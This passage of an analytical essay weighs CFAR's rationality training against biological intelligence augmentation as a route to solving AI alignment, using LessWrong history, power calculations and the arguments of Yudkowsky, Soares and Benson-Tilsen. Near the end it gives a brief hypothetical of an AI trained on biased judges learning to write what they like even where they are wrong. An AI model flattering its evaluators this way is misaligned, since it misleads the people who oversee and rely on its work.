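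Disagreement among judges also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose training raises research quality by 0.3 standard deviations, and any two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.3. The average of three judges' scores would have a reliability of 0.56, so the measured effect would be only 0.3 × √0.56, or about 0.22. By the usual formula, the trial would need about 310 people in each group. If scores on the first proposals have a correlation of 0.5 with the later scores, adjusting for them would reduce this to about 230. At 25 people per workshop, CFAR would need nine or ten workshops for the trained group alone, which would take more than two years at four workshops a year.

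It would make sense to run Arnold's experiment first, since it needs fewer people and gives an answer within months. If trained people did no better on unfamiliar puzzles than people who had only practised, the case for the long trial would be much weaker, though the reader who brought up Darwin could fairly reply that early science needs other skills. If the trained people did better on the puzzles but their research was no better a year later, Arnold's critics would be right that the puzzles are too unlike alignment. If they did better on both, that would be strong evidence that CFAR gave up on a goal that better methods could have reached.

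## From rationality training to biological augmentation

Nobody has run Arnold's experiment or the slower trial with working researchers, so nobody knows whether better training could have achieved what Salamon hoped for in 2016. Meanwhile, some of the people most pessimistic about AI have come to favour using biology to make people more intelligent. The routes they discuss are selecting or editing embryos, editing genes in adult brains, implanting brain tissue, giving drugs, stimulating the brain from outside, and connecting brains to computers or to each other. One possible explanation is that they tried to train better thinkers through CFAR, failed, and turned to biology instead. This can be tested against what they wrote and when.

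### An idea older than CFAR

LessWrong's members were discussing ways to raise intelligence before CFAR existed. The *Intelligence Amplification* page on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists 44 posts, five of them from before CFAR took its name in July 2012. The earliest is Yudkowsky's *Growing Up is Hard*, from January 2009. That June, another member wrote about cognitive enhancement as a way to reduce existential risk.

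Yudkowsky was cautious about the idea then. By 2011, he had written that he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans built a friendly AI (the earlier term for an aligned one) before anyone else could. But he thought AI might be easier to create than augmented humans, in which case waiting for better humans could be fatal. He wrote that he "may switch jobs" if someone found a way of augmenting people that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

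Wei Dai, another early LessWrong writer, was keener on augmentation. In July 2011, the month Salamon and her colleagues incorporated the charity that became CFAR, he argued that building a safe superintelligence must require some minimum level of intelligence. Humans seemed barely clever enough to build an unsafe one, and he thought it would be a surprising coincidence if both tasks needed the same level. He suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, and trying to delay AI until they grew up. He also considered whether people could settle such questions of strategy by learning about cognitive biases and doing exercises to counter them, but thought this wouldn't be enough because people's intuitions differed so widely.

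Wei Dai also reported that Justin Shovelain had recently circulated a paper arguing for enhancing people before building AI, and that most of its two dozen or so readers agreed or nearly agreed. Shovelain was working that summer on a survey of methods, which was published ten years later. According to *Intelligence Amplification Map* (Anders 2021), Joe Corabi led the research and wrote up the map in 2011 with Shovelain's help, and Geoff Anders, who founded Leverage Research, wrote the covering report.

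Corabi looked at 46 methods and rated those he could on the size and importance of their effect, their chance of working and their cost. His categories included mental exercises, meditation, drugs, diet and brain stimulation, but not genetics. Only four memory techniques, such as imagining the things to be remembered at points along a familiar route, seemed likely to have notable effects. The others he could assess seemed unlikely to work or unlikely to do much. Although the group found little promise in most training in 2011, it then chose cognitive training for closer study. Because the methods ranged so widely, "intelligence amplification" in an old post may not refer to biology at all.

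The clearest early link between CFAR and augmentation comes from September 2013, when Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that he doubted a safe AI needed a team of people with IQs above 200. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could probably work it out in 50 to 150 years, if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against builders of unsafe AI. If they failed, he thought it would probably be for lack of rationality and philosophical skill. He wasn't confident that either improves with IQ above about 140, and he knew too many very clever people with what he considered terrible ideas about AI. He wrote that CFAR had plans to find out whether those skills could be trained beyond the level of LessWrong's best members, but would need to grow a lot first.

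Muehlhauser's post is as close as anyone came to making the choice between biological augmentation and rationality training depend on CFAR's results. By his reasoning, CFAR's success would have made augmentation less necessary, and its failure would have removed a reason for optimism. But he didn't say that failure would lead him to favour augmentation, which he thought might do harm by speeding up economic growth and leaving less time to make AI safe.

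### What the pessimists said later

In a March 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on large AI training runs. In a podcast interview the next day, he said alignment would not be solved in a few years, and that a sane planet would "shut it all down and work on human intelligence enhancement". He called enhancement a Hail Mary pass, a last-resort long shot, and doubted that there was time for genetically engineered people.

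One of the long shots Yudkowsky listed was close to what CFAR had tried to teach. People rationalise when they start with what they want to be true and work backwards to reasons for it. He suggested putting people in MRI scanners and switching on a light each time they did this, so that they would gradually learn to do it less. This would still be practice, but with the quick, external feedback that Salamon thought CFAR's classes had lacked. It would work only if researchers found a pattern of brain activity that reliably marks rationalising, and Yudkowsky didn't claim that anyone had.

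In *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, a LessWrong dialogue from about the end of 2023, one participant suggests scanning people's brains as they practise better habits of thought, then finding out how to suppress the parts of the brain that get in the way. The participants see the techniques and the technology as complementary. They mention CFAR's handbook as worth studying with brain scans, and they praise Arnold's group.

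The dialogue also quotes Yudkowsky's then-recent guess that "non-upgraded" alignment researchers, even with a century to work on the problem, would settle on something that sounded like a solution but wasn't, and everyone would die. A hundred years is in the middle of the range in which Muehlhauser had expected ordinary clever people to succeed. CFAR's record doesn't explain the difference, because the two predictions came from different people, and Muehlhauser had warned in 2013 that Yudkowsky disagreed with parts of his post.

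In September 2025, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. On the book's companion website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that augmented people might notice when they were rationalising or falling for confirmation bias. Rationality training is supposed to improve the same skills, but the page doesn't discuss it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who now works on intelligence amplification, gave different reasons for favoring it, though he would seem to fit the story best. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), about human intelligence amplification and existential risk, he wrote that he had always taken it for granted that more brainpower is good for humanity, and that he believed it would reduce the danger from AI "partly" because Yudkowsky says so.

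| Date | Who | What they said | Did they mention training in reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | Wei Dai | Produce more geniuses and delay AI | Yes; not enough to settle questions of strategy |
| September 2013 | Muehlhauser | Rationality is probably scarcer than IQ | Yes; CFAR might find out how far it can go |
| January 2022 | Salamon | CFAR got less far than she had hoped | Yes, but she didn't propose biology |
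| March 2023 | Yudkowsky | Stop AI and enhance people | Only with a brain scanner |
| December 2023 | Yudkowsky | Researchers who aren't upgraded would fail | No |
| October 2024 | Benson-Tilsen | Strong amplification is the only way forward | Yes, as one of several aids to thinking |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Augmented people might catch their own biases | No |
| November 2025 | Benson-Tilsen | More brainpower is good | No |

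None of the people who mentioned training said that CFAR's results had turned them towards biology, and the rest gave other reasons for turning to it. In 2024, Benson-Tilsen listed noticing rationalisation among aids to thinking, alongside mathematical proof and search engines. This shows that he had considered training, but not that CFAR had disappointed him.

The people closest to CFAR did not turn to biology, which is evidence against the idea that disappointment with CFAR leads people there. Salamon's explanations in *Comment reply* were about feedback, motives and group pressure, and she went back to running workshops. Arnold, who had practised CFAR's techniques for years, designed a new kind of training. The two most prominent advocates of augmentation had both spent years on alignment research. One reader, who had gone from studying augmentation to working on alignment, remarked that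 Benson-Tilsen had done the reverse.

Yudkowsky knew CFAR well, and its slow progress may have made him more pessimistic about what ordinary researchers could achieve, even if he didn't give that as a reason. This is a reasonable guess, but not a view that can be attributed to him.

### Rival explanations

The dates of the 44 posts give another rough test.

| Period | Posts on amplification | What else was happening |
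|---|---|---|
| January 2009 to July 2012 | 5 | CFAR did not yet have its name |
| August 2012 to December 2018 | 2 | CFAR was running workshops |
| 2019 to 2022 | 6 | CFAR stopped its workshops, and Salamon explained where it fell short |
| 2023 | 13 | OpenAI released GPT-4, and Yudkowsky called for a halt |
| 2024 | 10 | Interest in genetics grew |
| 2025 to April 2026 | 8 | Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, and CFAR returned |

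The first three rows fit the story fairly well, since interest almost vanished while CFAR was busy and returned as CFAR faded. But the big rise came in 2023, more than a year after Salamon's account and three years after the workshops stopped. Other events that year could explain it. The list is also a poor measure of opinion, because it includes posts on photographic memory and laziness, and because the number of posts on any subject depends on how busy the site is.

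MIRI's low opinion of progress on alignment, including its own, is probably the most important of the other causes. On the companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares describe humanity as nowhere near a solution. Yudkowsky said in 2022 that nothing about the problem was impossible in principle, and that people could probably build a safe AI if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Someone who believes the problem is solvable but nowhere near solved will naturally look for better researchers. CFAR could have contributed to this pessimism, but so could the many failed proposals for aligning AI.

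Many people also came to expect powerful AI sooner. By itself, this should have made biological augmentation less attractive, because children with better genes take twenty years to become researchers. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview thought there wasn't nearly enough time for even one generation. Shorter timelines strengthened the case for augmentation only indirectly, by persuading people such as Yudkowsky that governments must halt AI development. If they did, people would have to decide how to use the extra time.

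Finally, the science changed. Geneticists can now add up the small effects of many DNA variants into a score that predicts IQ. According to Benson-Tilsen, these scores explain more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ between people. The two posts with the most votes on GreaterWrong's list are both about genetics: one on editing the genes of adults (December 2023) and *How to Make Superbabies* (February 2025). A new tool can attract people who have never considered whether training works.

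### The argument for augmentation

Whatever led people to it, the case for augmentation may be right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with CFAR. Yudkowsky and Soares's version depends on these premises:

1. Alignment is solvable, but today's researchers can't solve it and can't reliably tell whether they have.
2. They can't learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure could kill everyone.
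3. AI can't solve the problem for them.
4. More intelligent people could.
5. Biology can produce such people without changing their basic motives.
6. Governments can stop the race to superintelligence for long enough.

The companion site explains the first premise with alchemy. Believing that you can turn lead into gold ought to feel different from knowing how to do it with nuclear physics, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. Scientists still cling to pet theories until experiments force them to let go. This is usually harmless, but one person's mistake with superintelligence might wipe out humanity.

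Einstein is the example for the fourth premise. He worked out general relativity from a few hints, long before anyone could observe clocks drifting on satellites. Yudkowsky and Soares think people one or two steps beyond him might find and correct their own flaws in dozens of ways. They expect that such people would still make plenty of mistakes but wouldn't be systematically overconfident in a new field. This is an untested hope, since nobody has met such a person. Einstein himself spent much of his later life on a unified theory that never worked.

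Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge doubts about the last two premises. Biotechnology researchers have told them about promising approaches, but If Anyone Builds It describes the prospects as very uncertain. They say augmentation would not be a solution if an AI breakthrough came in 2028 or 2032, and that it can't work during a race to build AI, since even augmented researchers would need years or decades. They call it the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown.

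*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, also suggests that augmentation might help even if augmented people couldn't solve alignment. They might be better at writing treaties and making institutions work, and they might speed up medicine and science so much that fewer people would see a reason to gamble on superhuman AI. The piece invites scientists and investors to get in touch.

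The list omits the premise that nothing easier would produce the same abilities. Even if the six listed premises are true, augmentation is worth its risks only if this one is too, and training is the obvious alternative. CFAR's modest results support the missing premise a little, but they are no evidence for the fourth, fifth or sixth, so they don't show that biological augmentation will work.

### Weak and strong methods

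Benson-Tilsen calls a method weak if it adds less than one standard deviation of intelligence and strong if it adds more than 2.5. He disagrees with people who would start with something easier, and thinks most new effort should go into strong methods.

His first reason is that he believes going from an IQ of 130 to 160 increases what a person can contribute by much more than going from 100 to 130, though he admits he has no citation for this. His second is that weak methods aren't much easier to find than strong ones. The hard part is learning which changes raise general intelligence rather than alertness, focus or mood. Anyone who learns this can probably develop a weak method into a strong one.

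He also thinks weak methods combine badly. Coffee and a good night's sleep both help, but adding more stimulants eventually makes people think worse. Small effects are hard to measure, and people get better at intelligence tests just by practising them. He worries that people choose weak methods to avoid the harder problem. He would rather have five researchers working on strong methods than four, plus a fifth who keeps urging the others to take piracetam, a drug some people use to try to think better.

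To compare the two, he calculates how much each would increase the number of people with an IQ of at least 160, four standard deviations above average. If a random tenth of the population gained half a standard deviation, such IQs would become about seven times as common in that group, and the total would rise by a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × 7, or about 1.6. If only one person in a hundred gained three standard deviations, everyone in that group who started at least one standard deviation above average would reach 160. Such IQs would become about 5,000 times as common in that group, and the total would rise about fiftyfold.

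He would still be delighted by a weak method that worked, calls his own distinction muddled, and admits that weak gains in adults could help the researchers much sooner than anything done to embryos.

### A small shift and the far tail

If training counts as a weak method, the same arithmetic seems to support it. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 3.5 million is more than 5 standard deviations above average. If a course added 0.2 standard deviations to everyone's ability, about the size of the gains in CFAR's survey, everyone who had been above 4.8 would be above 5. That group is about 1 person in 1.3 million. In a world of eight billion, the number of people above 5 would nearly triple, from about 2,300 to about 6,300, even though the gain would be too small for most people to notice.

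How much this matters depends on how much ability alignment requires. If 5 standard deviations above the mean is enough, another 4,000 people could make a great difference. Benson-Tilsen aims for 7, a level that only about 1 person in 780 billion would reach. Raising everyone on Earth by 0.2 through training would improve that to about 1 in 190 billion. The expected number of people alive above 7 would rise only from 0.01 to 0.04, so almost certainly nobody would reach that level.

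There are good reasons to doubt that training works like this. The gains in CFAR's survey were mostly in self-reported habits and moods, which can't be added to intelligence. Benson-Tilsen's complaint about weak methods also applies, because someone who plans better may still be unable to follow a more complicated idea. The calculation also assumes that everyone gains the same amount. If a course mainly fixes bad habits, the best thinkers may gain less because they have fewer to fix. With a gain of only 0.05 at the top, the share above 5 would be 1 in 2.7 million, not 1 in 1.3 million.

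The effect of training also depends on whom it reaches. Suppose the roughly 1,900 people in CFAR's longer programmes had an average ability 2 standard deviations above the general population's, with four-fifths of the population's spread. The expected number who are more than 5 standard deviations above the population average would then rise from about 0.17 before training to 0.44 after it.

The bell curve itself is doubtful this far out, because no test can reliably measure such ability.

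A defender of training could reject this calculation because, on Stanovich's view, training is meant to help people use the ability they have. If a researcher at 3 who notices when she is fooling herself does better work than one at 5 who doesn't, counting people above 5 is the wrong way to measure the benefit. Ruth, the researcher with the stalled tool, needed to think of setting a date for stopping, which didn't require a higher IQ. The two methods might work best together. One reader told Muehlhauser in 2013 that a pill adding 50 points to everyone's IQ wouldn't make the world more rational, but that people who had taken it would learn more from CFAR.

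### Objections

*Nobody has tried long, intensive training.* A LessWrong reader made this point after reading that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted smarter people to take over alignment. He noted that people routinely spend three or four years on a bachelor's degree and two more on a master's, and asked why not try a programme of that length before giving up. CFAR's workshops lasted four days and Arnold's practice on physics puzzles took forty hours, so neither is much evidence about what a course of several years would do.

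Advocates of augmentation can't easily object that there is no time for such a course, because their own plan assumes a halt lasting years or decades, long enough to run the course several times and measure the results. A better objection is that many of the researchers who can't solve alignment have a doctorate, which is already long, intensive training. But doctoral students mainly learn a field, and few spend years predicting their own results and checking how often they were wrong. Most earlier attempts to teach skills that carry over to unfamiliar tasks have had small effects, so the odds of success aren't good, but a pilot with twenty people would cost very little compared with a new branch of biotechnology.

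A critic of *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* objected that wisdom matters more than intelligence, and that intelligence outpacing wisdom is "what got us into this mess in the first place". Benson-Tilsen answers that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult mental work, which people with more brainpower should do better. If someone tried to draw your blood with a needle just used on a person with HIV, you would pull your arm away at once, but only because you understand how an invisible virus spreads. He thinks that sufficiently clever AI researchers would feel the danger of their own work in the same way.

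The example works less well for AI than he suggests, because everyone who pulls away from the needle agrees about how HIV spreads, whereas very able AI researchers know the arguments for catastrophe and disagree about them. Benson-Tilsen concedes that even very smart people can talk themselves into falsehoods when it suits them, but he believes this becomes harder as the danger becomes more concrete. The main difficulty is still Muehlhauser's doubt from 2013. If rationality stops improving with IQ somewhere above 140, people one or two steps beyond Einstein might be no better than anyone else at noticing when they are rationalising. That would undermine the fourth premise and be a reason to train augmented people as well.

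*AI companies would benefit too.* If there are many more brilliant people, some will build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks making everyone less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger, and that today's level is unlikely to be exactly the safest, so a higher one is probably better. This puts the burden of proof on his critics but leaves out timing, since more intelligence could be good in the long run and still shorten the current AI race.

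He also argues that good outcomes need more understanding than disasters do, so he expects extra brainpower to help the careful side more. For example, anyone with a knife can injure a patient, but helping one takes a surgeon's knowledge of where to cut and what to do afterwards. The argument is plausible for a surgeon, who can train for years before operating, but less reassuring in a race, because the careful side has to finish first.

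Many people who work on AI would rather use AI systems than augmented humans for alignment research, and OpenAI's plans include automating it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't would be clever enough to be dangerous. They add that researchers couldn't train it properly, because nobody has a set of correct answers to train it on.

Yudkowsky has illustrated the second point with an imaginary essay contest. A funder asks for essays on what it gets wrong about AI, and its judges always give the prize to someone who says the danger is even smaller than they thought. An AI trained on those decisions would learn to write what the judges like, even where they are mistaken. He said the same would happen if MIRI were judging.

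This is a serious difficulty, but augmentation doesn't fully avoid it. Ordinary people would have to judge whether the augmented researchers had succeeded, and if they can't recognise a correct solution from an AI, they can't recognise one from a genius either. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that people have reason to trust other humans, who share their basic feelings and values. But trustworthy researchers can still make honest mistakes, so the plan relies on the augmented researchers knowing when they are wrong.

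*Augmented people might seize power.* Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this worry is reasonable. They suggest choosing people who are already visibly altruistic, raising their intelligence slowly, and having them work in an institution with well-designed incentives. CFAR taught Murphyjitsu but seldom applied it to its own long-term goals, which is a small example of how hard it is to build such an institution.
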